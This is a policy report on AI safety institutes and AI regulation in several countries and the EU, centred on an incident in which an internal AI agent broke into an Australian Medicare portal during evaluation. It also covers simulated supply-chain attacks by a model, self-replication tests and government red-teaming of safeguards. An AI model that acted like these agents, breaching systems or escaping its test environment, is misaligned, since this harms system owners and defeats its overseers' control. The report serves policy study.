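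Australia's AI Safety Institute relies on memorandums of understanding with developers and joint tests with other countries' institutes to get access to models. Officials planned to have in-house testing running by the end of April 2026. Fraser (2026) reported on 22 July that the institute had recently appointed a general manager. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the institute released its first publication in August, a commissioned study of what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact. By then an agent had broken into an Australian government website, and nobody in the government knew.

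### The Medicare intrusion

The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from documents tabled in Parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

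The agent entered four government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports in the Guardian and elsewhere. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, after the Hugging Face break-in led it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. OpenAI apparently did not notice the intrusion for about the first 55 days, then knew about it for the other 29 without telling the agency. Sam Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, earlier in September and, according to Marles, did not mention the intrusion.

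The government then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips that was checked once a day. Staff read the email on 11 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, when they also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of the flaw until nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

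Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the Medicare portal breach while at the United Nations in New York. On 24 September, White described it in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better.

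### Who could have acted

The institute could have done little to prevent the intrusion, even with a larger staff. The agent was running inside OpenAI during training and evaluation, a stage that pre-deployment tests do not cover. The institute had no right to be told about the incident or to see OpenAI's logs. It later took part in the government's review with other agencies.

Other public bodies had legal powers, but these did not fit the case well. The police can investigate computer crime, but Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data applies only to a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI said the intrusion was unintentional, and the company will not face criminal penalties over it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, objected to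 a defence in which "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The privacy regulator can seek penalties for serious breaches of privacy law, but the agent apparently took no personal information. The Signals Directorate can help a victim investigate and repair its systems, but it does not punish developers.

This was a hard test for the 2025 policy. The institute's page calls Australia's laws effective and "largely technology-neutral", which may well be true for harms such as an AI product that misleads consumers. But a law that depends on a person's state of mind is less neutral, because an AI agent can do what would be a crime for a human hacker without anyone at the company intending it.

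### The turn to a regulator

Australian policy had begun to change before the government knew of the intrusion. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that in July 2026 Albanese promised to set national AI standards in law, with a bill expected in early 2027. A new Office of AI in his department would draft the standards. The plans mostly concerned data centres. The Greens senator David Shoebridge complained to SBS that the office would have no statutory powers and amounted to "a single door" in the prime minister's office.

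After the disclosure, safety became a much larger part of the plan. On 10 November Albanese announced that the law would create a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, with the power to impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, allow independent evaluation of their models, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. Bot Mutiny also lists duties to manage serious risks and publish safety frameworks. The incident is the best explanation for why the legislation now includes a safety regulator, although the move towards legislation had already begun.

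Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed law. Controls that apply during development would at least cover the stage when the intrusion happened. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery, like the one in Britain's cyber security bill, would have brought the news about four weeks earlier, but it would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed. The announced duties do not include a power to block a release, and the government has not said whether its institute will carry out the independent evaluations.

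The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The review found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which work for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify an incident of this kind. Many of the recommendations ask officials only to "consider" or "explore" a change, and accepting them created no new duty to report, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes.

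Two of the recommendations could conflict. One would protect developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. The other raises the possibility of criminal penalties, including an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. A company's lawyers will hesitate to report an incident if the report could be used to prosecute the company. Parliament could reduce the conflict by protecting prompt disclosure and punishing concealment more severely, but reporting recklessness promptly does not undo it. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough.

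A parliamentary committee suggested another way to get access to models. In October it advised Albanese to let companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies could see them early, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted independent experts inside the leading companies. The government's review similarly recommended encouraging developers to do research and training in Australia to "maximise leverage".

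Such a condition would depend on companies needing land, electricity and data centres, and would be most effective once a company had built in the country. But a company could move a training run elsewhere, and the US government could still ask an American developer to withhold a model, as it did in September.

By early December Australia still had no AI regulator. The committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations. Its subjects included a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The bill is due in Parliament in 2027, more than two years after Husic proposed mandatory testing.

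### India

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute operates under a government programme called the IndiaAI Mission and has no founding statute. It works as a hub for research at universities and other organisations.

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. They assigned the institute research, testing and technical advice, and proposed a governance group to co-ordinate policy across ministries. The guidelines are not binding, so the institute can test only what developers choose to share or have already released. If it finds a danger, it has to persuade the IT ministry, which has powers over online platforms under the Information Technology Act, or a regulator such as the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises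 banks.

On 1 March 2024, before the institute existed, the ministry tried a stronger measure, telling platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested or unreliable models to Indian users. Start-ups and lawyers objected, partly because the legal basis was doubtful, and the ministry dropped the demand two weeks later. The demand resembled American de facto licensing, but the Indian ministry had no equivalent of Lutnick's export letter to use against a company that refused.

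Since 2022, India has required organisations to report cyber incidents to the national cyber response agency within six hours of noticing them. This rule would have been little help in a case like Medicare, because the victim did not know about the intrusion and only the developer could have reported it.

### Japan

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body linked to the economy ministry. Unlike the agency, the institute has no statute of its own, and the AI promotion law that Parliament passed in May 2025 does not name it.

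Japan's 2025 AI law created a strategic headquarters for AI under the prime minister. It requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures, and requires the government to investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. After an investigation, officials can offer guidance and advice. The law contains no penalties and no power to take a model from a developer or hold back its release. Officials can issue orders only under another law, such as the personal data law.

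Japanese lawmakers wanted to encourage the use of AI, and government guidance carries more weight in Japan than its legal status suggests. A Japanese company that deals with the same ministry every month has good reason to follow its advice. An American developer with a small office in Tokyo has less reason to, and may also be under pressure from its own government. The Japanese institute can give technical evidence to the officials who advise developers, but if a developer rejects their advice, the 2025 law gives them no further recourse.

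### South Korea

South Korea launched its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Under the law, the science minister "may" operate a safety institute, whose tasks include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and supporting the law's safety requirements. This statutory mandate is weak because "may" leaves the minister free not to operate the institute at all.

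The statutory powers belong to the minister. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the ministry. When the minister suspects a breach of certain duties, officials can demand documents and inspect a company's premises. If they confirm the breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative, whom officials can serve with orders.

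These powers are narrower than a general power to block releases because they depend on a breach of the law. A developer that had done all the required risk management could release a model even if the institute found it dangerous. The law also gives the institute no right to test a model before release. The institute can advise the ministry on whether a company's risk assessment is adequate, which is more than the Japanese institute can do under the 2025 law, because South Korea requires companies to produce one.

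The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, for offences such as ignoring a corrective order. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI or Google, but either company could lose government contracts if it were publicly found to have broken the law. The ministry also announced a grace period for fines of at least a year, until January 2027 or later, and said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as a death.

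### Statutory mandates and statutory powers

South Korea's institute has a statutory mandate, which makes it harder to close or redirect, but it has no statutory power to give orders to developers.

| Country | Does an AI law provide for the institute? | Can the institute compel a developer? | Who can act on its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No; it is a branch of a department | No | Existing regulators and police; a new regulator if Parliament passes the 2027 bill |
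| India | No; it is part of a government programme | No | The IT ministry and sector regulators, under existing laws |
| Japan | No; the 2025 law does not name it | No | Ministries, through guidance and advice or under other laws |
| South Korea | Yes; the science minister may operate it | No | The science minister, through document demands, inspections and orders, with fines suspended until at least January 2027 |

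## The European Union: testing tied to enforcement powers

The European Union's testing body, the AI Office, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The AI Act of 2024 grants these powers. It places the heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the South Korean threshold. These developers must evaluate their own models, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

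### Documents, access, measures and fines

The Act sets out the main powers in four articles. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if documents are not enough to judge compliance or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Office must consult a board of the member states before it evaluates a model. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it.

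*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies the access that the Commission can request, which includes the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so that usage limits do not spoil a test, and make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. AISI has to negotiate for all of this.

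Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101*. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, withholding information and refusing access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for the last two. At 3%, a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million for refusing access, compared with about $20,000 for ignoring an order in South Korea.

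None of the four articles creates a licensing requirement. A developer can release a model without the Office's approval and does not have to submit each new model for testing.

### If a developer refuses access

Suppose a developer sells a new model in the EU, and the scientific panel warns that it could help attackers shut down power grids. The AI Office asks for the developer's test results and finds them inadequate. It may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then adopts a decision requiring the developer to hand over the model's weights within two weeks, and the developer refuses.

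Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter the developer's offices and copy the model. Officials could still test the commercial version, with its safeguards in place.

The Commission could fine the developer for the refusal, but it would first have to send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer could then see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the whole file without redactions. If the Commission imposed a fine, the Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase it, though the case could easily last longer than the model's commercial life.

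Taking the model off the market would deal with the danger sooner, but the wording of Article 93 would leave such a request open to challenge. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and the developer has just prevented the most useful evaluation. This condition does not apply to restriction, withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore request withdrawal based on the panel's alert, the thin documents and its tests of the commercial version. The developer would object that this evidence was too weak to justify the harshest measure, and a court might agree.

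The developer would also have a right to respond before any such measure. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that gives AI developers the procedural rights in the EU's product surveillance law. That law normally allows at least ten working days to reply, but authorities can act sooner in an emergency.

The Commission's implementing regulation also provides for interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. To impose these measures, the Commission must provisionally find that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Refusing a valid demand for access would break the Act, so a refusal could meet the first condition.

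Interim measures are the EU's closest equivalent to a power to block. A developer could challenge them because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention them, and the Commission added them in a regulation that was supposed to settle procedure. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only lets it do so faster.

The developer could end the dispute earlier by offering to fix the problem, perhaps by adding safeguards and letting outsiders test them. The Commission can make such commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle without a formal finding against them. A settlement is likely here too, because it would give the Commission its safeguards and let the developer keep selling its product.

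Anthropic had much less protection in June, when the letter that stopped Fable 5 gave no details of the danger. An interim EU order could come almost as suddenly, but it would have to be based on a breach of the AI Act.

### When the powers took effect

Under the original *Article 113*, the developers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers did not start until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office could ask developers to cooperate but could not punish them for refusing.

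Amending legislation kept the 2026 start date for these powers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the powers did. It postponed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. These delays did not apply to frontier models, and the Commission confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules for those models on schedule.

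Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, qualifies for this extension, but Fable 5 does not. The extra time matters little for frontier models, because the leading companies replace them so often, but it matters more for older open-weight models that other businesses have built into their products.

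### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) in the EU, wrote that the Office had been very cooperative until then.

According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission sent no request to others because it was already in close contact with them. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The requests were preliminary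 and might lead to formal investigations, according to the AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing the same report, adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

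It is unclear whether the Commission could fine either company for the break-ins themselves. Lawyers told reporters that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the stage that pre-deployment evaluations also miss.

The Commission has two possible replies. It could point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although a company that believed its agent was in an isolated environment would say that it had conducted no such test. The better reply is probably Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's *development* as well as its sale or use. Euractiv reported in the summer that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face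 break-in under the Act. This suggests that OpenAI did not want to rely on the exemption, though it does not settle the law.

All the enforcement reported up to early December consists of requests for information. The reports mention no compulsory evaluations, requests to withdraw a model or fines. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the Commission took more than a year to fine anyone under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms.

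Politics may slow enforcement further. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU in July of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". The Commission had just announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law for digital markets. Researchers and campaign groups still urged the Commission to use its AI powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which backed the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

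### A small staff for large powers

The right to demand a model's weights is of little use to the AI Office unless it has staff free to test them. In July the Office had 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

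The EU's coming powers did little at first to help it gain access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Britain's AISI was testing the model in April 2026. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, according to Agence Europe, which quoted Virkkunen as saying that access would become mandatory, where necessary, in August. Until then the EU, like Britain, depended on goodwill, and it had fewer specialists to help attract it.

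With these two teams, the EU has its testers and enforcers in one office, as Britain would if ministers turned AISI into a regulator. The EU has chosen this arrangement for speed, at some risk that developers may be less candid.

Outside experts can make up for some of the missing staff. The Act's scientific panel has 60 members, most of them academics, and the Commission can appoint them to test a model without a separate competition. The Commission can also keep a list of other approved evaluators. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises the Office on testing.

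Independent evaluators are hard to find because the people who know frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them. The Commission must consider an evaluator's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an evaluator, but applying the rule strictly would shrink a pool that Christoph already considers small. Experts who receive a model's weights also need security good enough to prevent theft, which few university departments have. The AI Office held a workshop on these questions and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

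For routine supervision, the Office relies on evaluations that Article 55 requires developers to run. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can show that they have met their duties. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories report their tests and safeguards to the Office. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed.

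The Commission is likely to trust companies that sign the code more, and to send more requests for information to those that don't. This is a sensible use of a small staff, since it focuses attention on companies that have promised less. But signing is weak evidence that a particular model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Companies still do much of the assessment of their own models, although the Commission can demand their documents and run its own evaluations.

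### Germany and California

Germany's new AI security institute is a national testing body in a country where binding rules on frontier models already apply. The institute cannot enforce those rules, because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce them against developers of general-purpose models. If German testers found a serious danger, they could not order a developer to give access to its model or withdraw it, but they could take their evidence to the Commission, which could do both. AISI has no equivalent authority to send such a finding to. The German institute could also supply some of the expertise the AI Office lacks, if the two share results quickly.

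California has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models at release and notify the state's emergency services office of critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But SB 53 creates no government body to test models, so officials have to judge a company mainly from its own reports, other people's research and whatever employees reveal. A developer could comply with the law while overlooking a dangerous ability in its model, and nobody in the state government would be responsible for finding it.

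### The objection that binding powers delay releases

Opponents of binding rules argue that such rules keep useful models from the public. A company that risks a fine of 3% of its turnover may launch elsewhere before its lawyers finish the EU paperwork. GovAI's figures fit this argument, since developers delayed or withheld a larger share of releases in the EU than in Britain.

Most of that delay cannot come from the powers in Articles 91 to 93, which are only months old and do not make anyone wait for approval. Other European laws can also cause delays. In 2024 Meta declined to release an image-processing model in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but its dispute with regulators was about using personal data for training. The AI Act's duties for such models did not begin until the following year.

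Supporters of the Act can also argue that some delay is worthwhile. If a developer holds back a model for three weeks to finish testing whether it helps people attack power grids, European customers lose three weeks of use but get a better-tested product. This argument applies only to time spent on testing, because filling in forms or guessing how the Commission will interpret the research exemption protects nobody. The Commission could shorten such delays by publishing its interpretation, which would require no new law and very few staff.

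## What evaluations change when no one is bound by them

The European Commission has barely begun to use its new powers, so almost all the evidence about what government tests achieve comes from tests that developers agreed to. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that this work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure. Other testers have also adopted AISI's methods, which gives it some influence beyond the models it tests.

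### Repairs by developers

The best-documented repairs date from 2025. That July, CAISI worked on ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and use a computer for a customer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the centre had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

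OpenAI would almost certainly have fixed these flaws whoever reported them, because its customers were at risk and the repair was quick. CAISI's contribution was finding them. OpenAI had already tested the product itself, and devising the attack took knowledge of both ordinary computer security and AI agents. Without CAISI, another friendly tester might eventually have found it, but possibly after a criminal had.

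AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, versions of its models without some guardrails, its internal policies, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI corrected its software, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters, and AISI then attacked the safeguards again. By the end, anyone developing an attack that beat all the safeguards would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

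These repairs may not have depended on AISI. OpenAI's other tests of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours and involved other outside partners, so OpenAI would probably have found some of the same weaknesses without AISI. AISI also had help that no real attacker would get, and some of what it found might never have mattered in practice. But few private testers know as much about biological weapons as a government does, or can draw on its security agencies.

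Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic uses to detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both institutes attacked several versions, before and after release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched some weaknesses, but one attack led it to redesign the safeguards against a whole class of attacks. This is the best evidence of influence in either company's account, because a redesign takes a lot of work and Anthropic could have settled for a patch. Anthropic also pays members of the public to report flaws, and has found that they send many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks.

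Both accounts appeared on the same day, and both come from companies that benefit from showing that voluntary cooperation works. NIST also cited "concrete security improvements", but it referred readers to the companies' posts for the details, so its statement is not independent confirmation. The accounts are specific enough to be believable, but a company chooses which repairs to describe and has little reason to publicise a weakness it decided not to fix.

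The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later. AISI credited the improvement to extra layers of protection at several companies and more effort to find and repair weaknesses quickly, but it did not estimate how much its own tests contributed. Progress was uneven, and some very recent systems still gave way to basic attacks that anyone could look up.

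On the day AISI published those results, Narayan said that the government worked with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", according to Computer Weekly. This was too generous, because some of the flaws Anthropic described were found only after release, and AISI had got around the safeguards of every system it tested. OpenAI concluded that continuing cooperation could achieve more than a single test before launch.

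Some problems found in 2026 are harder to fix. In September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. A developer can block a known way around a safeguard in a day, but changing a tendency like this may require retraining the model, supervising it more closely or limiting what it can do. All of these are more disruptive than a patch, especially just before a launch. The quick fixes of 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to a finding that threatened its release date.

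### What governments learn

Before December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Trends Report* covered two years of work on more than 30 systems. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of AISI's simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to obtain computing power and copy itself onto it. By summer 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60%. In another study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a workable plan than those who had only the internet.

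Ministers could have learned some of this without AISI. Developers publish their own test results, and AISI used a method from METR, a non-profit evaluator, to measure the length of tasks that models can complete. It also used outside data to estimate that open-source models were four to eight months behind closed ones. But companies have little commercial reason to pay for a study of what novices can do in a laboratory, and they are unlikely to let a competitor attack their safeguards. An official institute can compare rival companies' models on the same private tests.

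AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, though it had thought that more capable models might resist better even without extra safeguards. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (an R² of 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on the effort a developer puts into them. If so, a government cannot count on gains in capability to protect the users of a careless company's model, which is a reason to set a minimum standard by law.

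The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said the findings would inform policy and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". It also restated the existing approach, in which regulators focus on how people use AI. Ministers had learned that some models were poorly defended, but they still relied on the developers to improve them.

This kind of knowledge also goes out of date quickly. In the *Trends Report*, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 it reported a doubling every few months, and recent models were ahead of even its earlier trend. A government that loses access for a month, as Britain did in the autumn, can miss a noticeable part of the change.

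AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave Andy Burnham a more alarming assessment on 29 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which they made public the next day, they described how companies were using AI to build their next models and saw evidence that this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but thought that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read out both passages at the Liaison Committee, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

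The directors also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI might therefore correctly identify a danger but be unable to recommend a reliable way to remove it. A regulator would have the same problem, because it could order a developer to wait but could not require a proven safeguard if none existed.

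The letter probably strengthened Burnham's statement more than it caused it. He received it only the day before the hearing, by which time he had already taken what he called "considerable advice", and he said the companies and other leaders had also influenced him. He also had reason for concern because the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. AISI contributed a technical judgement from people who had tested the models and had none of their own to sell. Burnham called the institute "a global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak with founding it.

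### Shared tools and methods

The AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect in April 2024. The software gives a model a set of tasks, lets it use tools and scores the results, sometimes with the help of another model. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for isolating agents during tests, and a program for analysing transcripts of their actions. In June 2026 it also began to release parts of the wider software behind its research. With Inspect, a small institute such as Australia's can start testing without writing all the software itself.

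University researchers, companies and private evaluators all need free evaluation software, so someone else would have published it if AISI had not. AISI probably made it available sooner and gave governments a common starting point. Common tools also make it easier for institutes to repeat each other's tests, which is useful when a developer disputes a result.

Institutes that adopt a popular testing method can also adopt its mistakes. Standard evaluations, for example, limit how much computing power an agent may use on a task. In 2026, AISI found that agents could solve harder tasks when it raised the limit, and that raising it also changed the estimate of how fast frontier models were improving. Any institute that copied a test with the old limit would also have underestimated what agents could do. By publishing the problem, AISI at least gave other testers a chance to correct their results.

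A legal power would add little to this kind of influence, because anyone can download Inspect without a developer's permission. But they can only run it on an unreleased model if the developer gives them access.

### The terms of a voluntary test

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed evaluators, developers and other specialists about tests of AI models. It concluded that the tests were useful but easy to game, and that they poorly predicted how models would behave in real use. AISI's access to some companies has improved a great deal since then. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave it prototypes, models without safeguards and internal documents, well beyond what ordinary users of a commercial product get. But the companies did so voluntarily and could provide less next time.

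AISI acknowledged in the *Trends Report* that its dependence on developers affects its testing. It sometimes tests a model version released later than the one it is writing about, or one with different safeguards from those customers get. It often cannot retrain a model, although an attacker with a copy of an open-weight model can. AISI therefore warned that it may underestimate what models can do.

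Time matters for the same reason. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a single leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the better setup, the model could reach a 25% success rate using about 13% of the computing power it had needed before. The few days AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not have been enough for this work, whereas a determined criminal can spend months on a model after its release.

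The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on tests by companies or by assessors the companies choose. This is an overstatement, because AISI and CAISI also test models, though only with the company's consent. The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so that developers could not pick the most sympathetic auditor. But the fees that fund the scheme would be optional, and a developer that stayed out could still choose its own auditor.

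### Unpublished findings and delayed releases

AISI's *Trends Report* did not name the models or companies behind its results. This was reasonable in a report about general trends, and naming a poorly defended model would have helped attackers choose a target. Without names, however, a hospital could learn that some recent systems had weak safeguards but not whether it was using one.

AISI publishes some unfavourable findings about named models. It published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, when it depended on American goodwill to regain its access, so it was apparently prepared to risk annoying a developer. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it has held back other results for fear of losing access.

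Private evaluators have similar problems. Anthropic commissioned METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI's help with writing code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence because it might help competitors. The reason is plausible, since the evidence concerned valuable techniques. But readers, who included people deciding whether to buy the company's shares, have to accept METR's estimate largely on trust. Byrne raised the redactions with Burnham at the Liaison Committee.

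It is even harder to find out whether a test has delayed a release. In their 2025 accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic described repairs but no postponed launches. The known delays of 2026 had other causes. Anthropic decided to keep Mythos from the public before AISI published its findings, and the American government acted on Fable 5 after a report from another company. But a developer might delay a launch by a week after a bad result and never explain why. The British government's claim that AISI helps companies make deployment decisions may therefore be true, but the government gave no example that anyone could check.

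### Models that recognise a test

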